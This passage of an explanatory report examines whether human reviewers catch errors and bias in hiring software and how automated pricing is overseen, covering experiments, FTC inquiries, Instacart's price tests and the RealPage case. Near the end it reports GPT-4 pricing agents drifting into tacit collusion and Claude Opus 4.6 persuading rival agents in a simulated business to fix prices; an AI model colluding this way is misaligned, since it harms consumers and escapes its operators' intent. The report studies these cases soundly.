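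The professionals followed both AIs equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed which applicants were successful. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

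The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The finding is awkward for the EU's AI Act, because human oversight is one of the Act's main safeguards.

The two experiments differ sharply in how closely people followed the advice. One likely reason is that the candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were almost interchangeable, so a recommendation could settle the choice. The professionals in the other experiment assessed applicants who differed visibly in education, income and interview score, and they had money at stake. Having a person in the process did not reliably remove the bias in either experiment.

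Data from real recruitment is more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has also given them a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men.

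| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, without review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' picks from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the suggestions, then searched | 0.85 |

The candidates recruiters picked were more balanced than the software's top suggestions, even though the platform hides candidates' names, photos and gender. Where recruiters used the software's list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top suggestions and 0.79 among the people they picked from it. The difference also holds within the same vacancies.

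The small advantage of using the list over skipping it is less certain. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, often based on how hard the job was to fill, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. Jobindex, where Kaya works, doesn't know who got the jobs, so the candidates on a more balanced list may be better, worse or no different.

### Reviewing an inaccurate tool

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older experiment by Dell'Acqua, is often cited as proof that better AI makes recruiters worse. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants met the standard. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it on eight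 applications before the 32 that counted.

| Recruiter's help | AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while recruiters with the better AI spent no extra time. That supports Dell'Acqua's idea that good software makes people less attentive. The evidence that it also makes their decisions worse is weak, because the one-point difference in accuracy between the weaker and better AI could easily be chance. The gap was larger, and borderline statistically significant, on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

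In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those with no AI. Popular accounts have reported that they did worse, including a book by the management professor Ethan Mollick that is quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

Collins points to a larger gap between the accuracy of the better AI by itself, about 85%, and that of recruiters who used it, only 74%. These averages, together with how often recruiters followed the AI, imply that they corrected about half of its errors and reversed about 22% of its correct recommendations. Those wrong reversals affected 18% of all applications, while the AI alone got 15% wrong, so the recruiters would have done worse than the AI even if they had caught all its mistakes. Recruiters given perfect predictions still wrongly overrode about 15% of them.

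Collins concludes that firms should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks such as guessing a maths score from a short CV. The conclusion is reasonable for that task, but an employer rarely has a tool proven to be 85% accurate, and a real recruiter can phone the applicant.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied overrides in real hiring decisions. Fifteen firms introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The data covered about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and firms spent weeks on paid training.

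Introducing a hiring test increased average tenure by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow when one rated green had applied and wasn't hired. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test missed, the people hired by managers who made more exceptions should have stayed at least as long as other hires. Instead, they left sooner. The researchers checked whether these managers had traded tenure for productivity, but found no sign of higher output per hour in the firms that measured it.

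The study was not a randomised experiment. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to allow for this and for differences between applicant pools. Their result concerns managers' average judgement, so some individual decisions to overrule the test may have been excellent.

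Professionals can also follow a tool too closely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased hiring advice, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software raised no alert. Most of these experiments measure errors of commission, because they show participants every case. A recruiter who never opens the low-ranked CVs makes errors of omission, so workplace reviewers may catch fewer mistakes than participants in experiments.

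### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, using standard deviations to compare unlike tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most hiring reviews.

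The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. Adding a person to a better-performing AI made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier study, in which the software was equally accurate on both.

| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
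|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 63% of the software's mistakes on the birds to reduce its error rate from 27% to 10%. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they fixed. People who are right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, have little basis for deciding which of the software's answers to reverse, but someone who knows birds can often see when an answer is wrong. A person and the software together therefore do better than either alone only when the person can tell in each case whether to trust their own judgment or the software's.

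These experiments mostly used older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again with generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

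AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked only small samples of this work, so the analysis probably contains some mistakes. Its main result still matches that of the earlier analysis, even though the two share almost no studies.

The same analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and an employer can divide the work badly. But the finding makes sense for hiring, where a recruiter who rereads a CV the software has just scored has no new information. In the experiments with AI interviews, by contrast, software gathered information and recruiters made the decision. *Better Together* (2025), another version of the study of applicants for technical jobs, reports that the AI's ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose CVs reveal least. The gain was 0.18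 for junior candidates and 0.08 for others, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

### The case against relying on reviewers

The best-known argument against relying on human oversight as a safeguard is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan. Green examined 41 policies, including laws and official guidance. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to override the software, and others called for "meaningful" oversight backed by explanations or training. All of them relied on people being able to oversee the software effectively, and Green argued that the evidence mostly showed they couldn't.

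On this view, an oversight requirement that fails is worse than having none. It legitimises flawed systems, because an agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable tool can adopt it by promising that a person will check every result. It also shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the output, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff could oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review that case before the tool went into use.

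Green wrote about governments, but both problems can arise in firms. An employer can defend a poor screening tool by pointing to the recruiter who confirms its rejections, and the recruiter may not feel free to object. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study. They found that participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out.

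### Reviewers who noticed the errors

The best-known counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the inputs, and screeners saw wrong scores without being told. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

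The screeners used the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the recommendation to investigate. They could not have been copying the software or ignoring it at random, because either way they would have agreed with right and wrong scores equally often.

The screeners had advantages that participants in experiments usually lack. They did this work every day, could look up the family's records themselves, and heard the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use. A score that conflicted with the other evidence could therefore stand out to them.

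The study provides limited support for human review. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, so they did not test whether screeners could spot the mistakes of a tool that was working normally. Screeners may notice a fault that gives a low-risk household a high score more easily than a consistent bias against some families. Responding better to wrong scores also does not prove that the screeners' final decisions were right.

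Still, the case weakens any claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. The Jobindex recruiters also improved on a tool's list, and they too had experience and could search the database themselves. Reviewers may add a few errors when the tool works well, but without them nobody would notice a sudden fault in an individual case.

This evidence weakens Green's proposal less than it weakens the broad pessimism behind it. If some reviewers catch errors and others don't, an employer has good reason to test its own reviewers before presenting them as a safeguard. A public approval requirement would be hard to apply to a private firm's choice of software, but a regulator could ask the firm for its test results.

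### Which remedies have measured effects

Asking people to judge before they see the software's answer has direct experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people from Spain judged whether defendants were guilty and were given wrong advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. The participants were laypeople. Because the experiment focused on wrong advice, it shows that judging first reduces the harm from bad recommendations, but not how much accuracy people lose by resisting good ones.

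Warnings can make people check more carefully. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave participants a dashboard for selecting applicants and varied the instructions. Those told that the system could make errors examined the information more thoroughly, and participants who checked more thoroughly tended to choose better. But in the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one despite an explicit warning. A warning may lead reviewers to check more without helping them decide what to do with what they find.

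The evidence for bias training is weaker. Before choosing candidates, some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise common in such training. They chose candidates who defied racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. A larger experiment could easily produce different results.

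Explanations of AI recommendations have had mixed results. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger improvements over people working alone, but did not show that the explanations caused them. An explanation may also make a bad recommendation more convincing. The professionals in Italy and Germany could see that the generic AI had marked an applicant down for being a woman, and its advice still influenced them.

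People seem to make fewer mistakes when they expect to answer for what they did. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Kupfer and colleagues merely told participants that they were responsible for the decision, and this did not make them check more. Paying for accuracy doesn't guarantee it either, since recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment reversed many correct recommendations despite the bonus.

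None of these hiring experiments isolated the effect of extra time on accuracy by randomly giving some reviewers longer than others. Recruiters with Dell'Acqua's weaker AI took about 50% longer than those with no AI and were three points more accurate, but they also had the AI's advice. At Jobindex, the balance between women and men improved from the CVs recruiters saw to those they opened, and again to the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention explains this, but recruiters also had more information about the CVs they opened. Twenty seconds is clearly too short to read a full CV, but the evidence doesn't show whether reviewers would catch many more errors in ten minutes than in five.

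Evidence from outside hiring supports planting cases with known errors for reviewers to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports add fictitious weapons to X-ray images partly for this reason. Recruiters checking an accurate tool may have the same difficulty because its errors are rare. Planted errors would make mistakes more common and give recruiters feedback, but this research did not test whether they improve accuracy with real applicants.

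### What an override rate can show

Many firms can easily report how often reviewers override the software. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 applications and overrides the software on 20, a rate of 2%. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Tool and reviewer | Errors before review | Overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, reviewer catches every error | 20 | 20 | 0 |
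| Weaker tool, reviewer catches only a few errors | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Weaker tool, reviewer reverses 20 files at random | 120 | 20 | About 135 |

A low override rate may mean that the tool rarely makes mistakes or that the reviewer rarely checks its decisions. If the 20 overrides were made at random, only two or three would correct an error, and the rest would create new ones.

A high override rate is no more reliable as evidence. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overrode the better AI about 26% of the time, and about 70% of those overrides were wrong. An auditor might take this rate as a sign of independent thought. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study who made the most exceptions would also have looked like the most active reviewers. Colorado's rules allow disagreement with a tool to be treated as evidence of independence, but that disagreement may be mistaken. An employer that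 set a minimum override rate would encourage staff to reverse decisions for no good reason.

The useful comparison is between how often a reviewer overrides wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. A reviewer who reverses 60% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones is paying attention and has good judgement. One who reverses 5% of each does no better than chance. The formula for errors after review uses these two rates, and they also distinguished the call screeners in Allegheny County.

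Employers usually don't know which outputs are wrong, but they can find out for a sample. They can have a second recruiter assess some files without seeing the score or the first decision. Disagreements would identify files worth investigating, though both recruiters could make the same mistake. Employers can also plant files with known answers that reviewers can't tell from real applications.

A test of reviewers needs enough planted errors to support a conclusion. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. An employer with several recruiters can combine their results to judge the process, but would need many more files to compare individuals fairly.

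The planted files should also cover different groups and kinds of error. A recruiter who corrects 80% of false rejections of men and 40% of false rejections of women corrects 60% overall if there are equal numbers of each. That average would look acceptable in a report, even though a wrongly rejected woman would be three times as likely as a wrongly rejected man to stay rejected.

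## Oversight of automated pricing

An employer can plant errors to test its reviewers only if they check individual decisions, and hardly anyone checks individual prices. A shop that reprices 20,000 products a day would need about 56 hours of staff time daily to give each new price ten seconds. Most of that time would be wasted, because a reviewer who sees a price of $12 for a bag of coffee can't tell whether the software worked properly. People have more influence when they oversee the whole system, by choosing the software's objective, data and price limits and by checking statistics on what customers paid.

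### How software sets a price

A pricing system starts with an objective, usually profit or revenue, though it might be to clear stock by a certain date. The system uses data such as costs and past sales to estimate how many units would sell at each possible price, then picks the price that best meets the objective. Suppose a bag of coffee costs a shop $6 and the system makes these estimates:

| Price | Bags sold per day | Revenue | Profit |
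|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $400 |
| $11 | 92 | $1,012 | $460 |
| $12 | 80 | $960 | $480 |
| $13 | 62 | $806 | $434 |

Of these four prices, a system that maximises revenue would set $11 and one that maximises profit would set $12, so the manager who chose the objective has already decided whether customers pay the extra dollar.

Estimates based on past sales can be wrong. If the shop raises its prices every December, when people buy more coffee anyway, the software may wrongly estimate that higher prices don't put customers off. Many firms therefore run experiments, showing different prices to randomly chosen customers or in different shops and comparing the sales. This gives better estimates, but some people pay more than others for the same thing during the test.

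Before publishing a price, the system applies any limits people have set, such as a floor, a ceiling or a maximum daily change. A missing limit can do more damage than a poor estimate. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen worked out how two sellers' software had produced that price. One seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. A ceiling on either seller's price would have stopped the increases.

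A price floor mainly protects the seller. In December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool that Amazon sellers used to keep their prices competitive, cut many prices to one penny.

Someone may also need to stop software that is working as its designers intended. During a hostage siege in Sydney that same month, Uber's system raised fares to as much as four times the normal rate in response to the rush of people leaving the city centre. Uber later offered refunds. In an emergency like that, an alert about unusual fares is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to suspend the increase at once.

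### Dynamic pricing, personalised pricing and pooled data

In dynamic pricing, the price changes over time with demand, stock or competitors' prices, but everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. In personalised pricing, two people may see different prices at the same moment because of the data the firm has about them. In pricing on pooled competitor data, rival firms give private information to one software company, which uses it to recommend prices to all of them. Every customer may then see the same price, but it may be higher than under normal competition.

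These practices can overlap, and each needs its own checks. A firm that uses dynamic pricing can measure how often prices reach the ceiling and how quickly they rise. A firm that uses personalised pricing needs to compare what different groups pay, including groups the software has no data on. Pooled data won't show up in a table of prices, so an inspector has to find out where the software's inputs came from.

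### What the Federal Trade Commission has found

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools and services they sold to other firms. The eight included Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and McKinsey. The staff's initial findings, published in January 2025, described tools that could use shoppers' locations, their browsing histories and how long they left items in an online cart (FTC, 2025).

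In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, the software identifies a shopper as a new parent and then shows them more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Each thermometer might cost the same for everyone, so a check for price differences would not detect this.

The study showed what the tools could do, but not how many people had paid more because of them. The FTC had questioned suppliers of pricing tools, not the shops that used them. Revionics, one of those suppliers, told reporters that it used no individual consumer data and based its recommendations on factors such as past sales, according to Fortune (2024). The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings, which Andrew Ferguson called "far from a comprehensive report" in his dissent.

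Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which on 28 October 2026 ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, where relevant, gig workers' pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so the answers are due around mid-December. The inquiry is a market study and involves no allegation that any of the companies broke the law.

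Several of the companies deny personalising prices. Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* that Delta said it had never used, tested or planned individual offers based on personal data. JetBlue said that demand and seat availability determined its fares. Walmart and Target deny using personal information to charge people more. Outsiders can't check these statements without the companies' records, but they can compare the prices different shoppers see.

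### The Instacart test

In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union did this with Instacart, the largest online grocery marketplace in North America. Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online carts at the same time and took screenshots. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 people took part in tests of two Target and three Safeway stores. The researchers removed incomplete or incorrect files and analysed the remaining 193.

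About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, for instance, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The researchers calculated that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. This is closer to a worst case than a typical loss, because a household would pay that much extra only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise have got the cheapest. In the test, one shopper with the cheapest basket still had the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

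It is also hard to tell whether the tests mostly raised prices or lowered them. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, so the others may have got a discount. But at a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest basket totals, which suggests that a minority there paid extra.

Age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain who got the higher prices. This fits Instacart's reply that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data in the tests. However, a sample of 193 people, mostly recruited through Consumer Reports, could easily miss a small price difference between types of customers.

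Instacart said that the tests were short, involved only ten retailers, and helped shops learn which prices mattered most to customers. Target was not a partner and said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged copying Target's public prices and testing how much to add to them. A shopper who complained to Target would have reached a company that was not running the tests.

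The researchers also found that shoppers saw different apparent discounts on the same final price. At one Safeway in Washington, a bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An auditor who checked only the final prices would miss this difference.

AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025. If Instacart really had chosen shoppers at random, a ban on using personal data to set prices would not have stopped the tests. Limits on the tests themselves would have helped more, such as a maximum gap between two shoppers' prices, an end date and a list of staple foods to leave out. Instacart had told retailers on its website that each shopper would see changes on only a few products, by a "negligible" amount. Routine statistics on how many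 products were being tested and how much prices differed between shoppers would have shown Instacart's managers whether that was still true.

### Who pays more

Some economists argue that charging people different prices can help poorer buyers. Suppose 50 better-off people would pay up to $20 for a product, 50 poorer people would pay up to $10, and each unit costs the seller $5. With a single price, the seller makes $750 by charging $20 and $500 by charging $10, so it will charge $20 and the poorer group will go without. With separate prices, everyone can buy the product and the seller makes $1,000.

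Now suppose the better-off group would pay only $12. A single price of $10 earns a profit of $500, compared with $350 at $12, so the seller chooses $10 and everyone buys. Separate prices would raise the profit to $600, but the better-off group would pay $2 more and the poorer group would gain nothing. Poorer buyers benefit from separate prices only if a single price would have been too high for them, which is less likely for bread than for business software.

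In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) tested personalised pricing in an experiment with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They estimated that it would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but those who would pay more would lose more in total than the others would gain. The customers were businesses, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on poorer households.

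What someone will pay also depends on their alternatives. A person without a car may accept a high price because there is no other shop within walking distance. In *Websites Vary Prices, Deals Based on Users' Information* (2012), Wall Street Journal reporters found that the office-supplies chain Staples tended to show lower online prices to people near a competitor's shop. Average incomes were lower in the areas where it showed higher prices. Groundwork Collaborative notes that Instacart advertises distance from a competing store as one way retailers can target offers.

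*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a test in which a San Francisco reporter changed a browser's location and found that customers in Phoenix and the Midwest saw lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms. That could mean that people from a richer city paid more. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course, depending on the customer's postcode. Asian Americans were nearly twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price, although the company set its prices by area, not ethnicity. The company could have discovered the disparity by comparing its price map with census data.

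*What the FTC Should Want to Know About "Surveillance Pricing"* (2024), from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the FTC should not restrict firms' pricing strategies without evidence of collusion or illegally obtained data. In a 2024 statement quoted by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Ferguson called personalised prices "ancient and commonplace" in industries such as insurance and credit. But a driver who is likely to crash costs an insurer more, while a bag of coffee costs a shop the same whoever buys it. The argument that personalised pricing helps the poor is sound for some markets, but there is little evidence that retailers price this way. A firm that relies on this argument could publish the average prices paid in richer and poorer areas.

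### How algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement

Competition normally keeps prices down because a seller that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals. If those rivals always cut their prices in response, the gain soon disappears, and pricing software can learn this from experience.

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They simulated two firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each choice will earn. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Each saw only the prices from the previous round. The researchers measured the outcome as:

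Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

Here *π* is the firms' average profit, *π*ᴺ is their profit under normal competition and *π*ᴹ is what they would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 under normal competition and 1 under monopoly. The programs usually reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9.

To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and to 0.56 with four. The two programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their prices, which made it doubtful that the same thing would happen in a real market.

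Language models arrive at high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked agents based on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit in a similar simulated market. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Nobody had told them to collude, but small changes in their instructions affected their prices. Agents warned not to undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more goods, though both groups stayed above the competitive price. The researchers traced the high prices partly to the agents trying to avoid a price war. A manager who writes a similar prompt could raise prices without meaning to.

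Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. The testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had persuaded competing agents to charge the same prices. A firm could find such an agreement in its message logs, but the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment exchanged no messages.

The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used sudden changes in stations' pricing behaviour to infer when they had adopted pricing software. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with local competitors. In markets with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

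A reviewer could approve every price in these examples without seeing a problem. Repeating Calvano and colleagues' test on a copy of the system would be more useful. The tester would feed it a rival's price cut and watch whether it retaliates and then returns to the old price. Ordinary price-matching can look similar, so the result would need careful interpretation. The firm has little reason to run the test because it profits from high prices, which leaves the job to regulators. They may struggle to act on the result, because US competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement between firms.

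### RealPage and landlords' power to say no

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents. Its products recommend a rent, which the landlord's staff can accept or reject. This is nominally human review before the decision, but the case shows that such review can achieve little when the problem lies in the system's data.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords to the case. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected private data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to all of them. It also alleges that RealPage used one model to predict whether a prospective tenant would apply for an apartment and two to predict whether existing tenants would renew.

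Rules called guardrails then altered the result. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and it could recommend rents above the ceiling but never below the floor. Another rule raised the recommended rent once enough apartments of a given type were occupied. According to the department, RealPage and the landlords knew that the software was designed to align the landlords' rents.

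The government also alleged that the software made it easier to accept a recommended rent than to reject it. Managers could accept recommendations in bulk or let an "auto-accept" feature do so. They had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, and a RealPage adviser who disagreed could take the matter to the manager's superior.

RealPage denied breaking the law. It argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, that it did not punish them for doing so, and that its software also recommended rent reductions. It also said landlords accepted far fewer recommendations than its critics claimed. Former employees had told ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations.

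The acceptance rate matters less than this dispute suggests. Suppose the software recommends $2,100 and the manager charges $2,080. That counts as an override, but the manager probably started from a figure based on competitors' private data. The manager may know whether the apartment will rent for $2,080, but not what the software would have recommended without that data.

RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025. The company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported. It agreed to follow these terms while the court considered them:

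- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- RealPage may not obstruct overrides, or require or reward acceptance.
- Each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance.
- The software must allow rents to fall below the floor by the same percentage as it allows them to exceed the ceiling, and the landlord must set that percentage.
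- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the software's code.

Suppose the floor is $1,800, the ceiling is $2,200 and the landlord allows 5% either way. The software could recommend anything from $1,710 to $2,310, whereas the old design would not have recommended less than $1,800.

The restrictions on data and the access for inspectors are probably the most valuable terms, because they deal with things a landlord's staff can't see. Critics considered the settlement too weak. One, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Landlords who all use the same software on published rents could still move their prices together, though coordinating would be harder without private data on leases and vacancies. Lawsuits by several states and a class action continued after the settlement, according to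 CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes further on shared software. It covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, private or public. It forbids firms to use or distribute one as part of an illegal agreement, or to coerce anyone into adopting its recommended prices. It also makes competition lawsuits easier to bring in state court, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But the rules on shared algorithms don't apply when firms use separate programs that learn to avoid a price war, as in the experiments.

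### Laws on telling customers

Since November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required most businesses that use personal data to set individual prices to display the statement "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The National Retail Federation, a trade association, had sued to block the law, arguing that it forced shops to make a misleading statement and violated their freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, reasoning that the statement was factual.

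A similar duty has applied in the EU since May 2022. Before a consumer buys something online, the seller must tell them if it has personalised the price through automated decision-making. The duty doesn't apply to dynamic prices that respond only to the market.

Neither law requires the seller to say which data it used or whether that data raised the price. In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which firms that conceal personalised pricing, or the types of data behind it, could face charges of unfair or deceptive conduct. Ferguson said the agency had no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). The FTC took comments until 21 November.

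Shoppers wouldn't learn much even from a list of the types of data used. Someone who learns that a $12 price reflects their location and past purchases still doesn't know whether other people are paying $10. They could find out if the firm showed the standard price beside the personal one, but the firm would have to define a standard price and could set it artificially high.

### State and city bans

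Some lawmakers have decided that notices aren't enough and have voted to ban surveillance pricing. By mid-November 2026, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle had passed bans, and New York City's council had approved one with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) reports that New Jersey's law covers personal data collected online as well as through cameras and sensors in shops. The state also suspended new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

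New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. The One Fair Price Act would ban prices based on data that can be traced to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location. It would also require firms to disclose dynamic pricing (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Loyalty discounts would remain legal, as would discounts for groups such as teachers and older people.

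Most people would want to keep those discounts, but the exemption is hard to police. A shop that charges $10 and adds $2 for certain customers ends up with the same prices as one that charges $12 and gives everyone else $2 off. A loyalty scheme that bases its discounts on a detailed record of each member's shopping can do much of what the ban is meant to prevent. Inspectors would need to see how the shop chooses who gets the discount, as well as its shelf prices.

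### The gap in Colorado's law

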